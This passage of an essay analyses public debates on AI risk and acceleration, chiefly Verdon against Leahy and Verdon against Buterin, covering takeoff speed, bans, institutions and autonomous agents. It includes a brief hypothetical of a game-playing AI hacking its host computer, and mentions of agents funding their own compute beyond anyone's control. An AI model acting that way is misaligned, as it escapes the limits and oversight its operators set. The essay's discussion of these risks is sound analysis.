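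The category error argument, if correct, would dismiss AI risk without any estimate of how likely a disaster is, but it refutes only those who expect AI to have human motives. The machine in Leahy's chess example, which he put to Hotz two months later, has no such motives. Harris and Andreessen did not resolve their disagreement. Making Sense lists alignment, war, dangerous information, regulation and economic inequality among their other topics, which is a lot to cover in a conversation that lasts under an hour in the public feed.

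Other hosts assumed that AI should go ahead. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Andreessen in January 2024 at a summit run by Andreessen's own firm. The episode, *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2024), opens with Cowen asking Andreessen which Beethoven symphony he would choose as his entrance music. They went on to discuss the best and worst parts of President Biden's directive on AI, and how the United States could deploy the technology faster. Harris had asked whether AI might be a catastrophe, but that question no longer comes up once a guest is explaining how to speed up its use.

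Andreessen's firm also published his conversation with the author Michael Malice two and a half years later. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), they discuss the fear that AI will replace people, and Andreessen argues that it will make people more capable. He says common fears about technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity. Plenty of history supports this reply to people who worry about their jobs, but earlier inventions did not make plans, so it is a much weaker reply to people who fear that nobody will control the machines.

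### What an opponent would have added

Some of Verdon's interviewers adopted his description of his critics. In the 36-minute interview *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale introduces e/acc as a response to "degrowth and doomer movements", as if the two were one cause. Allies asked even gentler questions. In a March 2023 Twitter Space that diyhpl.us transcribed, a participant named Amjad asked the founders what about their movement had "resonated".

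Factual mistakes also go uncorrected when the host is friendly. Hsu could not remember meeting a doomer who strongly believed in free markets, and Verdon called this an "interesting correlation". Someone who followed the subject might have named Emmett Shear, a self-described doomer who otherwise favoured acceleration. Hsu also told viewers of the documentary that effective altruism aims to maximise human pleasure and is very human-centric, although minutes earlier Verdon had mocked the movement for its obsession with the suffering of farmed shrimp.

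The Last Invention's *The Accelerationists* (2025), an edited documentary podcast, supplies the missing opponent in another way, by setting interviews with Verdon and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman against the concerns of safety advocates. The episode also contains an argument that Verdon's other interviewers barely touched: humanity already faces many existential risks, and although AI adds a new one, it might reduce the total by helping with the rest. The argument is reasonable, but it works only if the risk AI adds is smaller than the risks it removes. Anyone who makes it therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the danger from AI, which Verdon refused to give Fridman.

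Guests also lose out when nobody in the room can test their better arguments. Verdon told Fridman that his opponents expect a human-level AI to suddenly learn how to manipulate matter at the smallest scales and assemble tiny robots. He had spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter and said it was "much harder than they think". He argued that any system, however clever, must gather information about the world before it can control it, and that the experiments or very accurate simulations this requires take time and energy.

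This is the most specific reason Verdon gave for doubting a fast takeoff, and it draws on his own work. Fridman responded instead to the phrase "the other side of the aisle" and asked whether AI might one day divide people into camps like Republicans and Democrats. A safety advocate would have wanted to know how many experiments the system needs, and whether ten thousand copies of it could run them at the same time. The advocate might also have asked why a catastrophe requires tiny robots, since Yudkowsky had told Hotz that his own argument did not depend on them.

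## What happened in the 2024 debate between Guillaume Verdon and Connor Leahy?

Five weeks after Lex Fridman released his interview with Verdon, Machine Learning Street Talk released a debate between Verdon and Connor Leahy, whom the show billed as the world's second most famous "AI doomer". The moderator hardly ever intervened, so the two men chose the topics, and they spent little time on AI. Of the debate's roughly 160 minutes, the chapters titled for AI or existential risk take up about 14, while a single chapter on institutions and regulation takes up 36.

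The chapter lists for the podcast (from MLStreetTalk) and the video (from MLST, the same show) match, but each chapter starts five minutes and nine seconds later in the video because its introduction is longer. Viewers who took notes mostly used the video's times.

| Subject | Podcast | Video | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should any technology be banned? | 0:05:08 | 0:10:17 | 16 |
| Leaded petrol | 0:20:39 | 0:25:48 | 8 |
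| A method for collapsing the false vacuum | 0:28:57 | 0:34:06 | 6 |
| Dangerous aliens, then tolerance of risk | 0:34:56 | 0:40:05 | 4½ |
| Growth or other values | 0:39:26 | 0:44:35 | 13 |
| "Is" and "ought" | 0:52:38 | 0:57:47 | 10 |
| AI | 1:02:29 | 1:07:38 | 5 |
| War and global competition | 1:07:38 | 1:12:47 | 3 |
| Open-sourcing F-16 designs | 1:11:02 | 1:16:11 | 10 |
| Offence and defence | 1:20:37 | 1:25:46 | 8 |
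| Morality and value | 1:28:49 | 1:33:58 | 15 |
| What Leahy would do | 1:43:34 | 1:48:43 | 7 |
| Institutions and regulation | 1:50:36 | 1:55:45 | 36 |
| Competition or regulation | 2:26:41 | 2:31:50 | 6 |
| Existential risk and planning | 2:32:50 | 2:37:59 | 9 |
| Conclusion | 2:41:46 | 2:46:55 | – |

### Would Verdon ban anything?

Leahy began by asking whether people should ever ban a technology. Verdon accepted that a ban might sometimes be right, though one impatient viewer said he took about ten minutes to answer.

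This mattered because effective accelerationists base their case against regulation on how little regulators know. Anyone who accepts even one ban concedes that someone can sometimes know enough to forbid something. The two sides can then disagree only about which technologies to ban and on what evidence.

They then discussed leaded petrol. Refiners used to add a lead compound to petrol to make engines run smoothly, and the exhaust poisoned people, especially children. Drivers had little reason to stop buying it, because they got the benefit while everyone nearby breathed the lead. The example is a problem for Verdon's view that markets eliminate harmful products, because it took governments decades of regulation to end the use of leaded petrol.

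The day after the podcast came out, Verdon took part in an X Space, which AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024) transcribes. A participant there made the same point about carbon, arguing that emissions harm everyone, so a libertarian can support making the emitter pay. The host then asked about universal basic income, and Verdon talked about that instead of the carbon argument.

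The leaded petrol example also slightly supports Verdon's position, because although the harm was enormous, people noticed it and survived to correct the mistake. In Leahy's next example, they would not have that chance.

In quantum physics, the vacuum is the lowest-energy state that the fields filling space can settle into. Ours may be only a false vacuum, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill, which stays put until something pushes it over the rim. If one small region fell to the true lowest state, the change could spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, including atoms. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely to happen by itself, if it can happen at all. Leahy posed a hypothetical in which somebody had found a way to cause it, and asked whether we would be doomed and whether the discoverer should hide the method.

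Verdon replied with his own hypothetical, asking what if there were dangerous aliens. He presumably meant that a civilisation that holds itself back could meet an enemy it is too weak to fight. Each example shows that some policy could be fatal, but not how probable that is. The two men then moved on to how much risk they would tolerate.

One viewer begged them to talk about the actual topic, and another replied that this was the topic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most are white or grey, but there may be a black one that destroys whatever civilisation draws it. On the second viewer's reading, Leahy wanted Verdon to say what he would do about a black ball before they argued about whether AI was one.

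### Growth and other values

Starting 39 minutes into the podcast, Leahy criticized growth as a goal. In the Space, Verdon had defined progress as an increase in the "scope and scale of civilization". Leahy argued that someone who values growth above all else will give up anything that gets in its way, including things Verdon would hate to lose.

His supporters recognised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target. Growth seems a fair stand-in for longer and better lives because it has mostly accompanied them, but it can also happen without them. The harder anyone pursues growth alone, the more likely they are to find cases where it no longer brings anything people want.

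The critic who had complained about false vacuums thought this argument could be used against any stated value. By the same logic, if Leahy likes puppies and friendship, nobody will grow food because everyone will be cuddling puppies. If he wants to stop AI, he should welcome human extinction because it would achieve that. The critic suspected that Leahy avoided stating his own values for this reason.

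One of Leahy's defenders distinguished ends from means. Leahy wants to stop AI because he thinks it would kill people, so extinction would defeat the purpose. Verdon, as this defender understood him, equates goodness with growth, and if so, he has no other ultimate value to limit it. This answers the extinction example but not the one about puppies, since Leahy values friendship for itself. A better answer to that example is that Leahy values several things for themselves, and each limits the others. An extreme case is therefore a problem only for someone with a single ultimate value, and Leahy needed to show that Verdon had only one.

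The dispute over "is" and "ought" began 13 minutes later. The philosopher David Hume pointed out that statements about how things are do not, on their own, imply anything about how they ought to be. In the critic's paraphrase, Leahy said that he cared about happiness, friendship and puppies. Verdon asked why he liked friendship and said that evolution had made him like it. Leahy told him many times that he was mixing up "is" and "ought".

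Viewers disagreed about whether Leahy was right. The critic thought Verdon hadn't made the mistake and that Leahy was using a philosopher's phrase to discredit him. A supporter of AI safety thought Verdon had made it, but wished Leahy had explained it right then so the audience could see it too.

Whether Leahy was right to object to the remark depends on what Verdon wanted to infer from it. Both men could accept the fact that evolution made people fond of their friends. That fact bears on values only with a further step, such as arguing that friendship arose because it helped groups grow, so people should really care about growth. That conclusion doesn't follow. Parents can know that their love for their children evolved because it spread genes, and still want their children to be happy and not merely fertile. Verdon does take a similar step in his wider doctrine, from what the universe favours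 to what people should promote, so Leahy was right about the doctrine even if he objected to the remark too hastily.

Leahy had worked out his own view of morality in some detail. In a discussion of Hume in MLST's *Connor Leahy* (2024), a collection of interviews from the day of the debate, he divides morality into three parts: knowledge, how to make decisions, and aesthetics. He would presumably put friendship in the third, as something he values without needing to derive it from anything. If he had said so at this point, Verdon could have asked why other people should share his taste.

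### The F-16 and Leahy's conditional questions

The first chapter about AI lasted five minutes before the conversation turned to war and competition between countries. Leahy then asked whether anyone should open-source the blueprints of the F-16, an American fighter jet. He pressed for an answer, said he was only testing Verdon's intuitions, and then asked whether someone should open-source an AI that could design an F-16.

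After the debate, Leahy explained on X that he uses such questions to get an opponent to accept or reject a conditional, "if X, then Y", before either of them argues about whether X is true. His example was to ask whether someone who believed AGI was dangerous would agree that nobody should open-source it.

An opponent who says no would publish the system even if it were that dangerous, so Leahy could spend two hours proving the danger without changing their view on publishing. If the opponent says yes, the danger is a crux and worth arguing about. Leahy said that more than one person he had debated had answered no. George Hotz came close to that answer in their 2023 debate, when he said he would rather die than accept the tyranny needed to ban a doomsday weapon.

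Leahy complained that opponents often misunderstand such a question, hearing "if X" as a claim that X is true and objecting that it isn't. He added that the method fails if someone takes twenty minutes to answer yes or no, because the time runs out. The chapter on his opening question had lasted nearly sixteen minutes.

The critic accused Leahy of assuming what was in dispute. According to the critic, Leahy built abstract models in which a technology kills everyone, got Verdon to react to them, and proceeded as if AI obviously fit them. Hardly anyone thinks people should build a machine that will destroy the world, but Verdon doubts that AI is such a machine. The critic wanted Leahy to give reasons for thinking it is, so that Verdon could dispute them.

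The accusation is logically mistaken, because someone can agree that a house should be evacuated if it is on fire without agreeing that there is a fire. But it is partly fair as a complaint about how the debate went. The method is a way of finding the disputed fact quickly, which is only useful if the speakers then discuss that fact. Leahy established early on that Verdon could accept a ban in principle, but he didn't argue directly that technology was heading for catastrophe until the last half hour.

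Someone asking a conditional question also needs to specify how dangerous X is. A person might publish a system that could kill a thousand people and save a million, but withhold one that could kill everybody, so an opponent who answers "no" to a vague question may only be imagining a smaller danger. A "no" also ends the argument about only one policy, since a person who would publish dangerous weights might still want the publisher to pay for the damage.

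In the Space, Verdon criticized this style of argument without mentioning Leahy's questions. He said rationalists start from wildly inaccurate assumptions, reason from them without a mistake, and challenge people to find a flaw in the logic. He compared them to mathematicians, who care most that a proof is valid, whereas a physicist discards a beautiful theory that disagrees with reality. By this account the error is in the premise, X, so he has little interest in answering questions about "if X, then Y". But he could have quickly agreed that Y follows from X and moved on to disputing X.

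The F-16 was a poor example, and even one of Leahy's defenders thought so. Someone who downloads the plans still lacks the factories, alloys, engines and trained pilots, and would face an air force that already has hundreds of jets. The next chapter, on offence and defence, dealt with whether a weapon favours the attacker or the defender, which the example leaves out. A viewer later illustrated the difference by comparing machine guns with an engineered virus. A large government has a hundred machine guns for every one an individual can get, but a virus that spread silently and killed after a delay would be cheap to make, while every patient would need expensive care that often fails. An AI that could design the virus would therefore be a harder test for Verdon's position than one that could design the jet.

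### Should e/acc want to collapse the false vacuum?

About an hour and a half into the video, Leahy returned to the false vacuum, this time as an objection to Verdon's goal. Verdon had said that e/acc aims to maximise free energy, the energy still available to do work, rather than entropy, which is roughly the degree to which energy has spread out and become useless. Leahy asked whether effective accelerationists should then want to collapse the false vacuum, which would release more energy than any civilisation could.

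The critic called this bad faith, since nobody could think Verdon wanted to destroy the universe. Another viewer, who also thought Leahy had debated very poorly, considered the question entirely fair. When people say they value something, listeners normally allow for sensible exceptions, but Verdon says his ideas come from physics, in particular the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which has no room for exceptions.

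The theorem compares a process with the same process run backwards. If a process produces an amount of entropy ΔS, then

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k),

where k is a tiny constant, named after Boltzmann, that sets the scale. A process that produces ten units of k is about 22,000 times as probable as its reverse. One that produces twenty is about 485 million times as probable. This is why a dropped egg breaks and never reassembles itself. The exponent contains the entropy produced and nothing else, with no correction for results that people would regret. If Verdon's idea of the good is whatever makes that exponent larger, this viewer argued, Leahy could reasonably ask about the largest exponent available.

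That is a good defence of the question, but it overstates what the theorem proves. The theorem shows that breaking an egg is more probable than unbreaking it. It doesn't show that, of two futures, the one that produces more entropy will happen, much less that anyone should bring it about. Any goal Verdon draws from the theorem must therefore rest partly on something else. He is then free to add exceptions, but he can't say that the goal follows from physics alone.

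Verdon's wording made the exchange harder to follow. Viewers who knew some physics pointed out that matter left to itself tends to lose free energy, so "maximizing free energy" is the opposite of what normally happens. One thought he should have spoken of using up free energy as fast as possible, to agree with his earlier writings. The answer to Leahy depends on which version Verdon meant. Collapsing the vacuum looks like a great success if the aim is to use up free energy, but it is a disaster if the aim is for a civilisation to capture energy and use it, because nobody would be left to do so.

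Verdon has also expressed another value that would rule the collapse out. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called it a smear to say that he would accept an AI that kills everyone. According to the commenter, Verdon has said he does not expect this to happen, because a world with less consciousness in it would be worth less. That gives him a reason to object to the end of the universe which owes nothing to growth. (It would protect human beings only if the machines that replaced them were not conscious.)

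Leahy may have asked his question in earnest. One defender thought Leahy wanted to find out whether Verdon would accept even the most extreme consequences of his principle, as some philosophers do. The defender described Nick Land, a British accelerationist philosopher mentioned in the debate, as willing to accept the death of all humans. The defender thought Verdon's moral feelings would stop him from going that far, and that Leahy was trying to make him notice this.

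### Leahy's alternative and the argument about institutions

Verdon asked the questions when the debate turned to what Leahy would do instead. Leahy said that he talks most about AGI, but "the thing I fundamentally care about is the stewardship of technology." If he had been born fifty years earlier, he said, he would have worried about nuclear weapons. He did not trust present institutions or leaders with very powerful technology of any kind. He thought people could build institutions that would handle it, but had not done so yet. He argued that the world had relied too much on luck so far, saying that twice during the Cold War a single person had stood between the world and a nuclear launch.

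Verdon agreed that people should make policy and improve institutions, but thought it was far too early to do so for AI. In much of the long chapter on institutions, the two men were therefore disagreeing about timing. Both distrusted the authorities. Leahy doubted their competence, while Verdon said in the Space the next day that he distrusted what they would do with more power, and that those who want a central authority over AI never explain who would keep it in check.

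The challenge is fair, and Leahy only partly answered it. In the interviews from the day of the debate, he said he wanted institutions that are dynamic, competent and incorruptible. Someone who fears a powerful regulator would also want to know how he would create such institutions and what would happen if they turned out to be corrupt.

Verdon thinks such an authority is unnecessary because people already control things cleverer than they are. In the Space, he gave the example of corporations, saying that no single person could design Apple's Vision Pro headset, yet people keep companies in line through trade and competition. He expected the market to control AI the same way, as he had told Fridman. But a corporation is made of human beings, who can refuse orders, leak documents and go to prison, and an AI that did all the work itself would lack those checks.

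Verdon also relied on institutions more than his slogans suggest. A listener in the Space had noticed Leahy hinting at what accelerated capitalism would do to other countries, and asked how it could spread to places that did not yet have it. Verdon answered that some countries cannot run capitalism until they get past the war and corruption that prevent them from having a working legal system. During the debate, Verdon had made a long speech about the freedom to choose between building things and living in the woods. Leahy answered with an old jibe that compares libertarians to house cats, which depend entirely on a system they neither understand nor appreciate. The jibe was rude, but Verdon effectively conceded most of its content with his answer in the Space.

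### The last half hour

After two and a half hours, the debate turned to existential risk itself. Leahy argued that people who keep rolling dice, and never plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, will sooner or later "roll death". He said he was not claiming to know which technology would go wrong or when. He had made the same point earlier by saying that the world is not ergodic, meaning that a player who can die in one bad round does not get the average result.

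The critic thought this was the first direct argument about catastrophe in the debate, but complained that it attacked a position nobody held. The critic thought it more sensible to keep going, watch what happens and stop if necessary than to stop now. One sign that would justify slowing down, according to the critic, would be if someone trained an AI the next year to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* and it instead hacked the computer it was running on.

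Verdon appeared to hold a similar view, but he said only that the time had not come and never named a sign that would show it had. Leahy asked when it would come and how anyone would know. When Verdon did not say, Leahy shouted, "You don't have a plan!"

The critic compared asking for a plan now to asking for one against overpopulation on Mars, or against microscopic black holes fired at the Earth from orbit. In the critic's view, the demand assumed that AI was moving so fast that there would be no time to plan later. Leahy's question about timing doesn't depend on that assumption. Anyone who says "not yet" has some idea, however rough, of what would change their mind, and the *Minecraft* example shows that the question can be answered in one sentence. Leahy's shout is harder to defend, because the lack of a plan is a serious failing only if people already need one, and he had not yet persuaded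 Verdon that they did.

Another viewer rewrote the comparison with Mars. The planet currently can't support anyone, so even one settler would be too many. In the new version, all of humanity is on its way there when someone asks about oxygen and someone else answers that they will work it out when they arrive.

Verdon gave a better answer in the Space than he had in the debate. He said "doomers" want an exact plan for controlling everything, but nobody can plan a complex system in advance. People can only act, look at the result and correct course, he argued, and should make that cycle as fast and intelligent as possible.

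Good engineers deal with unpredictable systems this way, but it works only if someone can detect an error before it does irreparable damage and there is a way to act on the warning. A pilot who steers by constant correction still needs instruments and a minimum altitude. So Verdon's method needs something quite like what Leahy had asked him for, a list of things to measure and the readings at which people would slow down. How confidently anyone can say that disaster is likely without such readings is a separate question.

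### The charge that Verdon switched between modest and bold claims

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took notes on the whole debate and found Verdon so inconsistent that he divided him into several personas. "Actually Based Beff Jezos" accepts that some technology may need limits and will discuss how much, and Mowshowitz would be happy to work with him. "Bold Based Beff Jezos" is civil but gets carried away with physics metaphors, makes sweeping claims, and acts as if he and the first persona were the same. A third, "Caustic" version insults people on X and did not appear in the debate.

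Mowshowitz complained that Verdon would say something very reasonable, then something much stronger a minute later, and often go back and forth several times. More than once, Verdon said something like "all we are saying is", though he claimed a good deal more within a few minutes before or after. Both debaters called this "bait and switch".

Verdon's statements about growth are the clearest example. He briefly admitted that growth and free energy were not the only things he valued for themselves, but in the exchange that led to the discussion of the false vacuum, he said that e/acc was about maximising free energy. Leahy's objection seriously undermines the second statement but does not affect the first. As long as Verdon could switch between them, Leahy could neither refute him nor agree with him.

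A day later, in the Space, Verdon made a similar switch on regulation. He compared capitalism to a program that regulators were slowing down and might crash, and told them to get out of its way. Some minutes later he said he was not in favour of "total zero top down control", and that some control could help if it was "super light touch", giving the Federal Reserve as an example. The wish for balance that he presented as a change of mind on Manifold in 2026 was therefore not entirely new.

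The second example weakens the charge that Verdon was using a deliberate trick. In a motte and bailey, the speaker retreats to the modest claim because somebody is attacking the bold one. But the participants in the Space admired Verdon and were not attacking him, and he offered the modest claim unprompted. He may talk in slogans and add the qualifications when they occur to him. The effect on an opponent is much the same, and Mowshowitz's remedy, that Verdon should fully own or disown each position, would work in either case. Leahy could have had him do this by writing down his admission about growth and asking him to confirm it before going on.

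### What each side conceded

Verdon conceded more than Leahy, partly because the two men spent most of the first two hours examining Verdon's views. He accepted that people might be right to ban some technologies, that growth was not his only ultimate value, and that institutions and policy needed work at some point. The first concession contradicts the idea that technology should always go faster, the second contradicts the simplest version of e/acc's ethics, and the third leaves only the timing in dispute. He set no threshold for any of these concessions, so they did not commit him to supporting any actual measure.

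Leahy conceded that he could not say when a catastrophe would come or which technology would cause it. He also accepted that a civilisation could become able to handle dangerous technology, so his opposition to acceleration is in principle temporary. He said his picture of how the world works was not very different from Verdon's, and Mowshowitz agreed after comparing both with his own. Mowshowitz also thought Verdon had asked Leahy some excellent questions, many of which have no good answers yet.

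Towards the end, Verdon and Leahy more or less agreed that both wanted humanity, or life in some form, to flourish and spread. The critic thought they should have established this in the first few minutes. Leahy could then have said that AI built too early would kill everyone, Verdon could have given his reasons for thinking the risk low, and the two could have discussed them one at a time.

### What happened on X afterwards

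Both men called the debate a good discussion at the time, but Verdon afterwards said on X that Leahy had been grandstanding.

He also made the more serious claim, in a post quoting an account called AI Safety Memes, that Leahy had called for violence, and he continued to label his opponents future terrorists. Mowshowitz checked the claim against the transcript. In the passage, Leahy was arguing that every society has to set bounds on competition. He used a violent thought experiment, which viewers remembered as the "headshot" comment, to show what competition without bounds would permit. He argued that people can settle for words because they have agreed not to kill each other and the state enforces that agreement. He did not threaten Verdon or urge anyone else to hurt him.

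Leahy's thought experiment about shooting was still a mistake. A viewer who otherwise sided with him thought it inappropriate because such an example can sound like a veiled threat to an opponent. Mowshowitz called it a tactical error and noted that Verdon had rightly objected at the time, though he didn't seem to feel in danger.

Verdon's own remarks in the Space on 4 February make the accusation harder to take seriously. Explaining why some countries cannot run capitalism, he said that people who ignore the law get sued, and that if they also ignore the lawsuit, others eventually resort to violence. He described law as the software version of power and violence as "the hardware on which it runs". This is very nearly Leahy's argument. Verdon added that a government with a complete monopoly on violence could become oppressive, but his real difference with Leahy here is over who should hold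 the weapons.

Verdon also invited Eliezer Yudkowsky to debate him. Mowshowitz welcomed the invitation but was not sure it would lead to a debate, and apparently it did not.

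## What was argued between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin in 2026?

Two years after debating Leahy, Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum. Like Verdon, Buterin wants most technology to advance quickly, but he disagrees with e/acc about which technologies should come first and how soon the most capable AI should arrive.

### Buterin's essay of November 2023

Buterin (2023) set out his position in *My techno-optimism*, less than a week after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. He was responding to a manifesto from the previous month, in which Marc Andreessen praised technology, markets and capitalism and attacked people who want to keep the world as it is. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm but argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. He wrote that some inventions improve the world much more reliably than others, and that some limit the harm others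 do. In his view, people have to choose the right ones deliberately because following the formula "maximize profit" will not automatically lead to them. He wanted defensive technology to come first and called this position d/acc. The cryptocurrency news site Unchained quotes him as saying that the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential.

Buterin illustrated the difference with three pictures of a path. Opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. Buterin sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad.

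The essay covers defence against physical attack, disease, computer intrusion and deception. Better ventilation would qualify as defensive because it makes every airborne virus less dangerous and is of no use to an attacker. Buterin has since used geography to explain why he connects defence with freedom, arguing that people on an island can be open and democratic because the sea protects them, whereas people on the Mongolian steppe must conquer or be conquered. His principle is harder to apply when an invention helps both defenders and attackers, such as an AI that finds software flaws, which owners can repair and thieves can exploit.

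Buterin took the accelerationists' main complaint seriously. On a chart of life expectancy over the past century, the world wars and the Spanish flu are visible, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh them. He concluded that even a decade of delay would be extremely harmful. He was therefore surprised by polls he had run on three platforms, in which large majorities preferred delaying a dangerous technology by ten years to seeing it monopolised, whoever the monopolist was. But the question assumed that somebody had to restrict the technology, so the answers may reflect distrust of monopolies more than support for delay.

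Buterin made an exception for AI, which he considered fundamentally different from other technology and worth unusual care. His reasons included existential risk and doubt about whether people who survived the arrival of superintelligence would like the resulting world.

Buterin distrusted central control on the safety side as well. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that the attempt to fire Altman made OpenAI's structure "seem like an abject failure", because a few unaccountable directors had made decisions based on secret information. According to Unchained, he thought both sides had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". His objection to the board applied whatever its members believed, whereas Verdon had complained about their beliefs.

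### The debate and its host

The debate came out on 25 March 2026, and again on 9 April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). a16z, a venture capital firm that backs AI and crypto companies, gains if AI advances quickly and if people come to see crypto as a remedy for the dangers. The firm discloses that it acts in its own financial interest when it invests in cryptocurrencies and token projects. Eddy Lazzarin, one of the two hosts, also recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause". The guests had interests too, since Verdon's company makes AI hardware and Buterin founded a blockchain.

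The published chapter list shows how they divided the time.

| Chapter | Starts at | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0:00:00 | 7 |
| Thermodynamics and first principles | 0:07:02 | 9 |
| Acceleration, entropy and civilisation | 0:16:04 | 12½ |
| The core disagreement | 0:28:29 | 4 |
| Comparison of e/acc and d/acc | 0:32:42 | 3½ |
| Open source, open hardware and local AI | 0:36:20 | 18 |
| Should AI be slowed down? | 0:54:18 | 8 |
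| Autonomous agents and artificial life | 1:02:35 | 18½ |
| Crypto as a trust layer between people and AI | 1:21:07 | 14½ |
| Closing arguments | 1:35:37 | 2½ |

Crypto got nearly twice as much time as the question of slowing AI down.

### Can people steer acceleration?

According to the a16z crypto show, the episode's main question was whether people can steer acceleration or it is beyond their control. The long opening discussion of thermodynamics is relevant to this question, but someone who accepts Verdon's argument from physics can still agree with Buterin about the direction of acceleration. A vaccine factory and a nerve gas factory may use the same amount of power, so people can't tell from total energy use which one they should build.

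The show described e/acc as going faster and d/acc as accelerating "carefully". This presents the disagreement as one about speed, which fits Verdon's view better than Buterin's. In a 2026 post quoted by Erdscribe, Buterin said his view of AGI was about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow". Under d/acc, some work, such as protection against epidemics, should go faster than it would if left to the market.

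The article *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* mixes a report of the debate with the two men's wider views. It describes their core disagreement differently, as one about how to stop a few companies or governments from controlling AI. In its account, Buterin relies on decentralised systems built for defence, while Verdon relies on broad, competitive progress, which he thinks spreads power faster than regulation or technical design can concentrate it.

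These two descriptions of the dispute are compatible, since someone who expects competition to spread power on its own has little reason to steer technological development. According to the article, the historical evidence for this expectation is mixed. The internet spread control over information for a time, but much of that control later became concentrated again in a few large platforms.

### Open hardware and local AI

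Verdon and Buterin both fear concentrated power and support open source. The chapter on open source also covered open hardware (chips whose designs anyone can inspect or manufacture) and local AI, which runs on the user's own machine. People who use a local model don't have to share every question with a company, and no company can take the model away.

The supply of chips is the hardest practical obstacle to this shared aim. Nvidia dominates the design of the specialised chips and TSMC dominates their manufacture, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft run huge clusters of them. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* treats this as the strongest e/acc objection to Buterin, because votes recorded on a blockchain do not change who owns the machines. But it also counts against Verdon,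 because the chip industry has advanced about as fast as any in history, yet fewer firms can make the most advanced chips now than twenty years ago.

Their agreement on open source is also limited. Under a defence-first approach, Buterin could support an open model that helps people repair their own software but oppose one that helps them design a virus. Verdon's call for something like a Second Amendment for computing power doesn't distinguish between defensive and offensive uses. He relies instead on a balance of power among the people who own the computing power, including some who would use it to attack.

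### Four years or eight

According to Coinlive, which relayed a report by the crypto news outlet PANews, Buterin said he was not opposed to AGI but thought it would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four. He added that computing power alone cannot accelerate paths that take account of people and their circumstances.

This reason for delay does not depend on the risk of extinction. More computing power may shorten the search for a drug, but it does much less to help a parliament agree on a law or a worker learn a new trade sooner. Verdon therefore can't answer Buterin just by doubting that machines will turn on people.

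Buterin's example was weaker. He said that some people build advanced technology while others in the same city are homeless, and called this an "extremely imbalanced acceleration" typical of American society. Four more years without AGI would not house anyone, so the contrast better supports his older claim that markets don't find the right direction by themselves.

Buterin's own essay suggests that delaying AGI by four years could lead to many deaths that it would have prevented. Those deaths have to be weighed against any reduction in the risk of extinction. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AGI prevented a third of those deaths from the day it arrived, a four-year delay would lead to 80 million more deaths, or 1% of the world's eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one percentage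 point. If AGI prevented every death, the reduction would have to be more than three points. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and expects four years of work to halve it, should accept the delay in either case.

The calculation assumes that a delay is possible, which Verdon doubts because he expects countries to cheat on any pause. If only the most careful developers slowed down, others would get there first and the four-year delay would achieve very little. Even if nobody knows how to bring about a delay, Buterin can still be right that a later date would be safer, but his claim would not yet be a policy.

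### Agents, crypto and the closing arguments

The longest chapter dealt with autonomous agents and artificial life. An autonomous agent is a program that pursues a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. The episode also covered how people would stay relevant among increasingly powerful systems, a question Buterin had raised in 2023. Fortune credited him with ideas for avoiding a future in which people are the pets of machine overlords, and in his essay he considers merging with AI as one happy outcome. Verdon has less reason to worry about human relevance, since his principles do not favour biological life.

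Verdon and Buterin then discussed crypto as a way for people and AI to trust each other. Buterin has proposed tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An AI company could prove that the model serving its customers is the one an auditor examined, while keeping the model's weights secret. The audit would still be needed to show whether the model was safe.

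Buterin has also discussed identity systems that no single authority controls, and votes on a blockchain about how companies use AI. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* describes these as concepts that Ethereum has not built into its protocol and raises two problems with the votes. A vote can take weeks just to reach a quorum, while AI changes within weeks or months. Token holders also vote in proportion to their holdings, so an AI company could buy influence over the body meant to check it.

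Autonomous agents make crypto both more useful and more dangerous. A program can hold a cryptocurrency key as easily as a person can, and the blockchain would keep a public record of its payments. But an agent could also pay for its own computing, and no bank could freeze its account.

The closing arguments lasted about two and a half minutes, which left each man little time to explain what would change his mind.

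### Did Buterin draw clearer answers than Leahy?

Buterin and Verdon spent a much larger share of their debate on AI than Verdon and Leahy had. The four chapters from open source to crypto take up about 59 of the 98 minutes, whereas chapters on AI or existential risk filled less than a tenth of the Leahy debate. A viewer who leaned slightly towards e/acc in practice wrote in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* that its opening was "insufferable", and blamed Verdon for dodging fairly direct questions.

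Buterin's reputation probably helped. He did not have to persuade Verdon that he was not opposed to technology, and Fortune had praised his empathy and lack of ego. By contrast, one commenter on *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* doubted that Leahy's persona was helping AI safety.

It is harder to show that Verdon's own answers became clearer. Buterin was the one who preferred eight years to four, and Verdon had been arguing since 2023 that competition protects people from monopoly. Verdon named no condition for slowing down when Greer asked him about China on Manifold a few months later, which would have been a natural moment to repeat one if Buterin had persuaded him to name it.

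Verdon and Buterin both like open source, which may have made it easier for them to avoid the hard question of what nobody should release. Leahy's insistence made for a worse conversation, but it got Verdon to admit that some bans might be right.

### Roon's question about a "machine god"

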